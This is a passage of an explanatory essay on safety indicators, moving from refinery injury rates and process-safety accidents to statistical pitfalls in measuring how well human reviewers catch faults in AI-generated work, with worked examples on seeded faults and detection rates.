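After adjusting for this score, they found no statistically significant link between the injury rate and either kind of accident. If there were no link, chance alone would produce patterns at least as strong as theirs about 14% of the time for accidents with injuries and 9% of the time for the others. Separate analyses of food processors and chemical manufacturers also found no significant link.

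There was slight evidence that plants with more than ten injuries per 100 workers had more chemical accidents that hurt people. Elliott and colleagues found no support for the idea that a low injury rate means a low risk of chemical accidents, and limited support for the idea that a high rate is a warning.

The study could have missed a modest link, because only 53 of the plants had an accident of the second kind. Both sets of records covered the same five years, so the study tested whether injuries and accidents occurred at the same plants but did not establish which came first. Damage of $100,000 is also a low threshold for a major accident. Elliott and colleagues called their results preliminary.

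### How much of an injury rate is chance

The recordable injury rate, also called the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), may be a poor predictor even of injuries. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) studied 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They found that 96% to 98% of the variation in the rate was random, that predicting future rates reasonably well took at least 100 months of data, and that the rate had no discernible association with deaths.

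They recommend reporting the rate as a range. A company with five recordable injuries in a million hours has a rate of 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 2.34. A company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working full time for a year, to state a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place.

The invented refinery from earlier had 20 injuries in 4 million hours, a rate of 1.0. The same method gives an interval from about 0.65 to 1.54. The 15% improvement its managers wanted to announce is well inside that range.

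Some of the study's numbers should be read with caution. Hallowell and colleagues report a total of 3.26 trillion hours, which is probably an error because it would mean the ten companies had about 109 million full-time workers. They also explain "96% to 98% random" by saying that their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials. This is a harsh test, because even a forecaster who knew the true risk at a site that expects five injuries a month would predict the exact number less than 18% of the time. Deaths are also so rare that ten companies might not have had enough of them to reveal a weak association.

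The confidence intervals do not depend on any of this, since they are calculated from the number of injuries and the hours worked. They assume that injuries happen independently and at a steady rate. A single accident that injures several people breaks that assumption and makes the true uncertainty larger than calculated.

BP's worldwide injury count fell by far more than chance could explain. Its executives' mistake was to treat that fall as evidence about the condition of their refineries.

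### Do small leaks and late inspections predict explosions?

If injury counts are poor predictors of major accidents, counts of releases and inspections should be better. The argument for them is mostly based on how accidents happen. Corrosion that causes a small leak can also cause a large one, and an untested alarm is more likely to be broken when a tank overfills. These are good reasons to fix leaks and test alarms, but they don't establish how much more likely a refinery is to explode if it has twice as many small leaks as its neighbour.

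As of 2026, there is little published evidence on how well the indicators predict major accidents. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, wrote in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) that decades of effort to find general indicators had "not provided much progress". Leveson has an alternative to promote, but others have had the same difficulty. A research report from BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, notes that rare catastrophes dominate many of the risks it deals with, which limits what past incidents can reveal about future ones.

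Researchers have tested leading indicators more often against injuries than against major accidents. Elliott and colleagues describe a safety management survey whose scores at 12 facilities correlated strongly with the facilities' average injury rates over three years. They add that it is very difficult to learn the same about major accidents because so few occur.

Hallowell and colleagues acknowledge that they had used the recordable injury rate to validate leading indicators in earlier research. This weakens part of the case for those indicators. If the rate is mostly due to chance over a few years and is not associated with deaths, an indicator that predicts it may be useless for predicting an explosion. CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR* lists other measures that Hallowell's research group has since proposed, including assessments of how well workers control high-energy hazards.

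API's refinery figures offer a rough check on whether smaller releases (Tier 2) predict larger ones (Tier 1). Tier 2 events rose in 2022, fell in 2023 and rose again in 2024, and each time Tier 1 events moved in the opposite direction the following year. Three small changes in national totals are very weak evidence, though, and Tier 2 events could still predict Tier 1 events at individual refineries.

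A proper test would follow each refinery's small releases and late inspections for several years, then see which refineries had large releases. It would have to adjust for size, because a large refinery probably has more releases of every kind, and for hazard, as Elliott and colleagues did. US refineries reported 440 Tier 1 events from 2021 to 2025, which may be enough data for this test, although fatal explosions would still be too rare to study this way. But API's public summary does not identify the refineries, so outsiders cannot do the analysis.

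### What a site can learn from its own counts

Even an indicator that does track the danger may change too slowly for a single site to notice. If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, they follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution:

chance of exactly k events = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here λ is the expected number of events, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1).

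Suppose a site expects four releases a year, and the plant deteriorates until it should expect eight. There is still a 10% chance that the site will have four releases or fewer in a year, and managers would then see an ordinary or even a good year although the risk had doubled.

The table shows how this chance depends on the number of events a site expects.

| Expected events before | Expected events after the risk doubles | Chance of seeing no increase over the old expected number |
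|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 41% |
| 4 | 8 | 10% |
| 8 | 16 | 2% |
| 12 | 24 | 0.5% |

An average US refinery counting its Tier 1 events is close to the first row. A site that expects four events a year can reach the third row by combining two years of counts, but it would then run at twice the risk for two years before the increase was fairly clear.

Managers also have to decide how many releases in a year should trigger an investigation. If the trigger is eight or more, the site will have a false alarm in about 5% of years when the risk is still at its old level, and it will miss the doubling in its first year 45% of the time. A lower trigger would catch more real increases but produce more false alarms.

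Smaller events happen more often, so a change in their rate is easier to detect. If a site normally has 40 minor deviations a year and the expected number doubles to 80, the chance of still seeing 40 or fewer is less than one in 100,000. But more common events are often less closely connected to major accidents, so managers can be nearly certain that minor deviations have increased and still not know whether an explosion has become more likely.

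A count of zero is the hardest to interpret. If a site averages r events a year, the chance of having none in n years is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n years without an event, a yearly rate of up to about 3/n is still consistent with the record at 95% confidence. Ten years without an event are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.3 a year, or about one event every three years. Showing this way that a plant's yearly chance of a catastrophic explosion is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without one.

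This assumes the plant stayed the same. If the company cut its maintenance budget two years ago, only the last two of the ten clean years describe the plant as it is now, and two clean years cannot rule out a rate of 1.5 events a year.

Pooling the records of many sites gives much tighter limits. A hundred plants with ten clean years each have 1,000 clean years in total, which puts the upper limit for the average plant at about 0.003 events a year. One badly run plant could still be far above that average.

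### How counts lose their meaning

These calculations all depend on the recorded number being correct. But people can change that number, without being dishonest, while the danger stays the same or grows.

Staff reports may leave events out. If the true number of releases doubles from four to eight while staff go from reporting all of them to reporting half, the expected count is still four. At Texas City, the CSB could find the unreported high liquid levels in the tower because the refinery's computers had recorded them. Sites that depend entirely on staff reports have no such records to check against.

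Another way is to change what counts. The chemical plant at Bhopal, India, which released a cloud of toxic gas in 1984 in one of the worst industrial accidents in history, had a refrigeration unit to keep its methyl isocyanate cool. Leveson describes how the plant turned the unit off, probably to save money, and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match. A monthly count of high-temperature alarms might have looked as good as ever, even though the chemical was warmer and the staff had lost their early warning.

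Changing a definition can be reasonable, as when API revised its rules for acids. A site can keep its trend comparable by counting under both the old and new rules for a year or two. At Bhopal, under the old rule, the temperature would have counted as above its limit as soon as the tank warmed up.

Activities recorded as complete but never done distort leading indicators in particular. BP's Cherry Point refinery, for example, closed its action item on fire water tests that nobody had done. Independent checks help, but even if an auditor finds that all 30 closed items in a random sample are genuine, almost 10% of all closed items could still be false, by the same reasoning as for years without an event.

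The pressures that damage a plant can also make its indicators less reliable. A shortage of technicians delays tests and makes it tempting to record unfinished tests as complete. An indicator may therefore be least reliable when managers most need it.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, five years after the Texas City explosion, BP lost control of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil and gas escaped and ignited on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from the contractor Transocean. The accident killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

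Both HSE and the Baker Panel had by then warned BP that injury rates could mislead, but the CSB found that the drilling business had not learned this. In preliminary findings presented in July 2012, its investigators concluded that offshore companies measured safety mainly through personal safety and infrequent lagging indicators, according to EHS Today's *A Better Process Safety Management System Might Have Revealed Deepwater Horizon Deficiencies*. Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012) reports that Transocean relied primarily on two metrics, including the recordable injury rate.

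Process Engineering's *BP 'slipped and tripped' to Macondo disaster* (2012) reports the CSB's finding that trade associations and US regulators, like BP and Transocean, had judged offshore safety largely by injuries and deaths. The industry had few common measures to use instead. API published RP 754 in the month of the blowout, and IOGP did not adapt it for drilling and production until the following year.

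EHS Today reports that the investigators suggested things a drilling company could have measured, including whether crews checked safety-critical equipment on time and how they responded to well control events, such as oil or gas flowing unexpectedly into a well. A company can record slow responses and learn from them long before a blowout. A count of leaks from pipes and tanks might not include them, which may be one reason measures designed for refineries were not enough.

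According to OHS Insider, the CSB's final report criticised both companies for including few process safety goals in performance contracts and bonuses, and for having boards that were not engaged enough in process safety. The Baker Panel had already raised both problems at BP in 2007.

Deepwater Horizon is strong evidence that companies can be clearly warned against relying on injury rates and still rely on them in another part of the business. It gives less support to the claim that better indicators would have prevented the blowout. The CSB's investigators claimed only that a robust set of indicators "might have revealed" many of the management failings beforehand, and someone would still have had to act on those failings.

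### Monitoring the assumptions behind a safe design

The last defence against an uncontrolled flow on the Deepwater Horizon was the blowout preventer, a large assembly of valves meant to seal the well. Leveson writes that many people in the industry believed these devices never failed, although ineffective ones had already contributed to several serious accidents. The preventer also had backup controls, but a backup is useful only if it does not fail for the same reason as the original, and here a single cause could disable both.

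Every safe design depends on assumptions about the equipment, the people who run it and the company that manages them. Some are wrong from the start, and others become wrong when the equipment wears, operators take shortcuts or the budget shrinks. Leveson proposes identifying these assumptions and monitoring them, and she defines a leading indicator as a warning that one of them has failed or become dangerously weak.

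The analysis starts with the losses to prevent and the limits that must hold to prevent them, such as a maximum pressure in a well. Analysts then work out how each limit could be broken, for example because two managers each think the other is responsible for it. Each indicator must specify four things. The table gives an invented example for the tower at Texas City.

| What to specify | Example |
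|---|---|
| The assumption | Operators can see the true liquid level during a restart |
| How to check it | Compare the level transmitter with an independent measurement |
| When to check it | Before and during every restart |
| What to do if it fails | Stop pumping liquid in until the two readings agree |

The action is part of the indicator because people tend to explain away bad news. Leveson wants companies to agree on the action before the warning arrives. She also thinks an independent group may need to do the monitoring, so that managers under deadline pressure do not judge their own warnings.

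The method also covers management. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA created an independent authority to approve exceptions to its technical requirements. The design relied on engineers waiting for approval. They might start working around reviews that took too long, so Leveson suggests tracking the average review time and investigating any increase.

Leveson disagrees most with other safety specialists about probability. Many companies drop a hazard from analysis if they consider it unlikely enough. Leveson would keep any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, because estimates of small probabilities have often been badly wrong. The lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787 were expected to fail once in 10 million flight hours, but there were two failures in the first 52,000.

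This produces a long list, and the obvious objection is cost. An early version of the method produced 250 potential risks for NASA's new authority. Leveson replies that most of them did not need continuous monitoring because the design could deal with them. She adds that the shuttle programme had been collecting 600 metrics a month before the Columbia accident, and none helped predict it. She also claims her form of hazard analysis is much cheaper than traditional ones. BP partly funded the research.

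Indicators based on a site's own assumptions are also harder to compare. Two refineries with different equipment depend on different assumptions, so their indicators will differ, and a regulator could not use them to rank the refineries as it can with Tier 1 rates. A company would probably need both common counts for comparing its sites and specific checks for running each one.

The evidence that the method predicts accidents is no better than the evidence for ordinary leading indicators. Researchers applied a related technique to a drinking water plant and identified 43 warning signs, six of which the plant already used. Its managers and staff thought 14 important enough to add to their safety system. They evidently found the exercise useful, but one plant's choice of indicators cannot show whether those indicators predict accidents. Leveson acknowledges that the approach needs more careful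 evaluation.

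## Why recorded AI errors can fall when human review gets worse

Human review of AI work depends on reviewers noticing most of the faults in front of them, which is the kind of assumption Leveson wants companies to monitor. The figures that organisations routinely collect don't show whether this assumption holds, and some of them look better when reviewers miss more faults.

### Figures that depend on somebody noticing

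Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to draft claims decisions, and employees check each draft before it goes to the customer. Managers can easily collect four measures, and an improvement in any of them has at least two possible explanations.

| Figure | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find fewer faults | The AI makes fewer | Reviewers miss more |
| Reviewers approve more drafts unchanged | The drafts are better | Reviewers have stopped reading closely |
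| Customers complain less | Fewer wrong decisions reach them | Customers don't notice, or have given up complaining |
| The insurer reverses fewer decisions | Fewer decisions are wrong | Fewer customers appeal, and nobody rechecks the rest |

All four figures depend on somebody noticing a fault and acting on it. A customer who receives half of what the insurer owes will probably complain. One who is overpaid probably won't, and one who can't tell how the insurer calculated the payment may never suspect a mistake. Complaints are therefore an unrepresentative sample of the errors that get past review.

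### One count with two unknowns

Let N be the number of items that reviewers check, e the share that are faulty, and d the detection rate. If reviewers record every fault they find, then:

recorded faults = N × e × d

escaped errors = N × e × (1 − d)

Suppose the insurer's reviewers check 10,000 drafts a month, of which 200 (2%) are faulty. At a detection rate of 0.8, they record 160 of the faulty drafts and miss 40. The table compares this starting point with two possible changes.

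| Situation | Fault rate | Detection rate | Recorded faults | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 0.8 | 160 | 40 |
| Reviewers get worse | 2% | 0.4 | 80 | 120 |
| AI gets better | 1% | 0.8 | 80 | 20 |

In both cases, the managers see recorded faults fall by half. The number of errors reaching customers triples in one case and halves in the other, but the managers cannot tell from the recorded count which has happened.

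A drop from 160 to 80 is far too large to be chance, whereas a change in a refinery's count of explosions could be. The managers would be right to conclude that something had changed, but more months of the same data would only make them surer of that. To learn what changed, they need a separate estimate of d, for example from seeded faults.

A growing workload can completely hide a fall in the detection rate. If the insurer doubles its volume to 20,000 drafts while the detection rate falls to 0.4, reviewers still record 160 faults a month, but escaped errors rise from 40 to 240.

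In one respect, the count of recorded faults is a worse measure than BP's injury rate. The injury rate barely responded to the danger of an explosion, but the fault count falls when reviewers get worse, which looks like an improvement. The storage site that tested only half its alarms had the same problem, because it found fewer faulty ones.

People also learn about the two kinds of harm differently. A refinery worker who breaks a wrist usually knows it. The worker may hide the injury or a manager may leave it out of the log, but at least one person could correct the record. When a reviewer misses a fault in a draft, nobody knows until it causes visible trouble. An anonymous reporting scheme might reveal hidden injuries, but it would not reveal missed faults. The fault remains in the draft, however, so someone can still find it by checking again.

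Complaints can help separate the two explanations. If customers notice and report a quarter of escaped errors, the insurer gets 10 complaints a month at the starting point, 30 if the reviewers get worse and 5 if the AI gets better. But complaints may arrive months later, and the share of escaped errors that customers report can change. Because customers report only some escaped errors, an insurer that treated complaints as the full number would overestimate its detection rate. It would calculate 94% at the starting point, when the true rate was 80%, and 73% after the decline, when the true rate was 40%.

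### A company that doubled its output of code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where output rose much faster than review. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

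The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
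| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. If the "before" shares apply to early 2025, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment also rose, by about two-thirds, so people did not work less. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

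The drop in comments could mean better code, and it does not measure the detection rate. Some evidence even suggests that reviewers took AI-written code more seriously. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those with the AI label got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to be merged or closed after the first human review.

The company's rough quality measures hardly changed. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He et al. call the merge rate essentially flat, although they report that it fell from 91% to 85%. This small drop could mean that reviewers rejected more bad code, or that developers abandoned more of the attempts that AI had made easy to produce.

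The flat revert rate is useful evidence, because developers would probably have reverted much more of the unreviewed code if it had been breaking the product in obvious ways. He and colleagues interpret the flat rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

They also found that in the week after merging AI-labelled code, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after merging other code. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than unusually burdened with repairs. The comparison leaves out repairs made by anyone else or more than two weeks after the merge.

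A revert rate can barely change even if many more errors get past review. Suppose that 1% of pull requests are reverted, mostly because plans changed or a release failed, and that developers revert one in ten escaped errors. If escaped errors triple from 40 to 120 per 10,000 pull requests, reverts rise from 100 to 108, and few managers would notice the rate going from 1.00% to 1.08%. Developers may fix the other errors with ordinary bug fixes, or not discover them for a year.

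A fault rate can also stay the same while the total number of faults grows. Three times as much code with the same fault rate contains three times as many faults, and someone has to deal with them all.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not cover defects, incidents or maintainability. They say the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review has become lenient or automated. Their study shows that approvals grew far faster than commentary, but it cannot show whether review caught a smaller share of defects. It also covers only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

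### How well people find faults in AI work

Many organisations rely on people to judge AI work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which depended primarily on human evaluation. Experiments can measure how well people judge AI work because the experimenters know where the faults are.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents whose work contained silent defects, which are faults with no error message or other obvious sign. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but those who missed a defect had never produced the evidence that would have exposed it, and some misread the evidence they did produce. An insurance reviewer might make the same mistake by confirming that every box on a claim form is filled in without checking the amount claimed against the policy.

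The participants' confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. An organisation that asked these reviewers how confident they were would have learned very little about which work needed a second look. Counting the tests they ran would also have been misleading, as was counting the alarm tests in which technicians pressed a button that bypassed the sensor.

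*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested, in three user studies, whether a better display would help people check the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors with large consequences. A new interface showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Review time and reviewers' confidence would therefore have been poor measures of whether the new interface made review more accurate.

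What reviewers believe about an AI can also affect how carefully they check its work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment whose reviewers were apparently language models working from instructions, so it can only suggest how people would behave. The reviewers checked briefs, 30% of which were faulty. When the instructions gave the true error rate, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookups, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. If people respond similarly, an AI system's good reputation could lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its faults, and the resulting drop in recorded faults would improve its reputation further.

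These experiments are small, and none measures the detection rate in a real workplace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. People in a laboratory may try harder because someone is watching, or try less because nothing depends on the result. The experiments are better evidence that reviewers' confidence and activity can fail to match their detection rate than of how many faults people miss at work.

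### Endoscopists before and after AI

Medicine has better records of how often specialists find what they are looking for. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. There is good reason to think this rate is a useful indicator, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

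Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined this rate at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen and was on only some days, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their careers.

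Before they began using the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused when it was off.

The adenoma detection rate corresponds to e × d, not to the insurer's d alone. It is the share of patients who have adenomas multiplied by the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one. If 40% of patients had adenomas in both periods, the doctors' success at finding them fell from 71% to 56%. But the detection rate would have fallen just as much if the doctors' success had stayed at 71% and the share of patients with adenomas had fallen from 40% to about 32%.

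The later group of patients was slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but it also included more men, who have adenomas more often. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, with the odds of finding an adenoma about 31% lower after AI was introduced. The groups may still have differed in other ways. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, found per colonoscopy was practically the same in both periods.

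Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, proposed other explanations in expert comments collected in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). He noted that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors might find less. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues had already listed the increase in colonoscopies as a possible confounder. They attributed it mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists.

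In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to treating the result as a simple loss of skill. They think that when a tool does a task reliably, doctors may practise it less and give more attention to other parts of their job. This becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that the study could generate hypotheses but not settle the question.

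A later Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 endoscopists who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a stand-in for the adenoma rate. That share was 29.7% in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. Among the six experienced doctors, it fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

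Both studies may be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill could be temporary. That would be better news for a hospital whose AI breaks down for months than for one that uses AI every day and relies on doctors to notice what it misses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

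The Polish figures also show how the choice of baseline can make a new tool look better than it is. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. A hospital that began keeping records when the AI was introduced would have seen that detection was higher with AI, but not that both rates were lower than before.

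### When fewer recorded faults are good news

When reviewers record fewer errors, a better AI system is often a plausible explanation. AI systems have been improving quickly, and if a new model makes half as many errors, reviewers should find about half as many. It would be a mistake to treat every drop as a sign that reviewers had stopped paying attention. An organisation that did so might also reward reviewers for finding more errors, and they could respond by marking trivial or imaginary ones.

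Automated review is another good reason the count might fall. Suppose the insurer adds an AI reviewer that finds and fixes 70% of faults before a person sees the draft. Of the original 200 faulty drafts, 60 remain. Human reviewers with a detection rate of 0.8 now record 48 faults instead of 160, and 12 escape instead of 40. Even if the human detection rate fell to 0.4, 36 would escape, slightly fewer than before. So the software company's decision to shift review towards automation could have been sensible.

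However, people may also struggle to find the faults that an automated reviewer misses. If human reviewers caught only one in ten of the remaining 60, then 54 would escape. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People may overlook missing information too, since nothing on the page looks wrong. Litvak did not measure how often the systems flagged errors that weren't there, and planted errors in psychology papers may differ from the faults in an insurer's drafts.

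Better AI can also make human review worse. *Counting the Bandages* cites earlier research finding that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. A reviewer who used to find a fault in every fifth draft may start to skim after reading 200 clean drafts in a row.

The insurer could then have a better AI system and still send out more errors. If the fault rate halves from 2% to 1% while the detection rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, recorded faults drop from 160 to 40 a month, but faults that escape review rise from 40 to 60.

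## Building indicators for human review of AI work

Nothing in HSE's six-step method depends on pipes or tanks, so a company can try it on human review.

Suppose a company sells payroll software. AI agents write 4,000 changes to its code each month, and 25 engineers review them, so each engineer reviews about eight per working day. The hazard is a fault in the agents' code. The accident to prevent is a faulty change that makes the software pay thousands of people the wrong amount or expose their bank details.

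### Four barriers and eight indicators

The company has four barriers against this accident. It assigns each change to an engineer who understands that part of the software. The engineer reviews the change and either approves it or sends it back. Automated tests then check the approved changes. After release, staff monitor the software so that they can undo a bad change before it does much harm.

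The table gives a leading and a lagging indicator for each barrier. The tolerances are only examples, and a real company's managers would set their own.

| Barrier | Type | Indicator | Tolerance | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Leading | Changes that went to a qualified reviewer, as a share of all changes | At least 95% | Reassign the others, or slow the agents down |
| Assignment | Lagging | Missed faults whose reviewer was not qualified, as a share of all known missed faults | None | Find out how the change reached that reviewer |
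| Review | Leading | Seeded faults that reviewers found, as a share of all seeded faults | At least 60% | Give each reviewer fewer changes, and add a second reviewer for payment code |
| Review | Lagging | Faults that a second team found in approved changes, per 100 changes it reread | None | Find out why the reviewer missed the fault, and search for similar ones |
| Testing | Leading | Merged changes whose final version had passed every required test, as a share of all merged changes | 100% | Run the missing tests, and withdraw any change that fails |
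| Testing | Lagging | Faults in service that a required test should have caught, per 1,000 merged changes | None | Repair the test and rerun it on earlier changes |
| Monitoring | Leading | Practice faults that staff noticed and undid within an hour, as a share of all practice faults | At least 90% | Change the alarms or the staff rota |
| Monitoring | Lagging | Serious faults that customers reported before staff noticed, as a share of all serious faults in service | None | Find out why no alarm sounded |

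Engineers qualify to review a part of the software by passing a test on it every six months without AI help. Each month, the company picks 200 approved changes at random for the second team to reread. A tolerance of "none" means that managers investigate every failure, as HSE recommends for lagging indicators, not that they expect no failures.

A missed seeded fault is like a failed alarm test, which Hopkins would call lagging. The indicator is in a leading row here because a seeded fault cannot hurt a customer if the company removes it before release, and because managers can act on a poor result before a real fault gets through.

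*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists conditions for effective human review of AI work in software security, with an indicator for each. The indicators include the share of seeded faults that reviewers find unaided, and how often reviewers overrule the AI compared with how often it is wrong. A reviewer who never overrules an AI system that makes mistakes isn't really reviewing its work. The article is conceptual and reports no new experiment.

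Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose indicators for companies that use AI agents to develop new AI systems. One is the share of seeded flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. Another is the time from when an agent does something wrong until people have dealt with the problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes 14 metrics for the same kind of company. One sorts defects in AI-produced work by how much human review the work had and when someone found the defect.

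Other work borrows more generally from safety engineering. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) pairs thresholds for how dangerous an AI system is with thresholds for how well its safeguards work, so more dangerous systems need better safeguards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a hazard analysis method that Leveson helped develop. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons for AI organisations from industrial and other disasters, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends that organisations specify which signals they will monitor and how often. These proposals help organisations decide what to measure, but they provide little evidence that the measures work.

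### Estimating the detection rate with seeded faults

Suppose the payroll company plants 50 faults in one month's changes and the reviewers find 20. The estimated detection rate, d, is 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40. A rough 95% confidence interval comes from this formula, where n is the number of seeded faults:

d ± 1.96 × √(d × (1 − d) ÷ n)

The result is 40% ± 14 percentage points, or 26% to 54%. The whole range is below the 60% tolerance, so the poor result is unlikely to be due to bad luck.

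In the same month, the reviewers record 80 real faults. If they find real faults at the same rate as seeded ones, there were about 80 ÷ 0.40 = 200 real faults, and 120 of them passed review. The ends of the interval give a total of roughly 150 to 300, of which 70 to 220 were missed. Although that range is wide, managers can conclude that reviewers probably missed nearly as many faults as they found, and perhaps many more. They could not have estimated the number missed from the 80 recorded faults alone.

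The company has to plant the faults across all the agents' changes, including any that skip review. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people eventually reviewed only 68% of pull requests. If those reviewers found 40% of the faults in the code they reviewed, they would find only about 27% of the faults in all the code.

The estimate also assumes that seeded faults are as hard to find as real ones. If reviewers find 40% of the seeded faults but only 25% of the real ones, the 80 faults they recorded are out of 320, and they missed 240, twice the original estimate.

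The second team can help check this assumption. Suppose it finds 12 faults in the 200 approved changes it rereads, or 6%. Reviewers approved about 3,920 changes without finding a fault, so about 235 of those would be faulty. Adding the 80 recorded faults gives a total of 315, and a detection rate for real faults of about 0.25. The second team probably missed some faults too, so the true rate may be lower still. However, 12 faults is a small sample, and 0.25 is only just outside the interval from the seeded faults. The company would need several months of rereading to be sure that its seeded faults were too easy to find.

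Ghanem proposes a ratio for comparing the two kinds of fault:

ρ = share of the AI's own faults that reviewers miss ÷ share of seeded faults that they miss

In this example, ρ is 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 1.25. Ghanem interprets a value above 1 as a sign that the reviewer and the AI share blind spots, which is most likely when the reviewer is another AI model with similar training. But the ratio would also be above 1 if the seeded faults were too easy, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

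Making realistic faults is hard. Litvak's first planted errors were so basic that AI models found nearly all of them straight away. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a similar problem with code. An AI reviewer found all five textbook bugs every time, but its detection rate for bugs that required knowledge of a particular business ranged from 0% to 100%.

If the payroll company copies faults that reviewers have already caught, its test faults are likely to be too easy to find. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real bugs from past projects. The best one found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging, but only 64.2% of those that people had discovered afterwards. The company would do better to copy faults that once got past its reviewers, although these still exclude faults that nobody has ever found.

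A reviewer could detect all 50 seeded faults by sending back every change, so the company should also track false alarms, meaning sound changes that its reviewers reject. It also needs a reliable way to remove the seeded faults before release, because one left in by mistake could cause an accident.

### What airports learned from planting false threats

Airports have tested people in this way for years. In threat image projection, a computer adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows them whether it had projected one. To monitor screeners' performance, regulators and airports use the share of projected threats that screeners find. In the EU, a screener with a low score has to take extra training.

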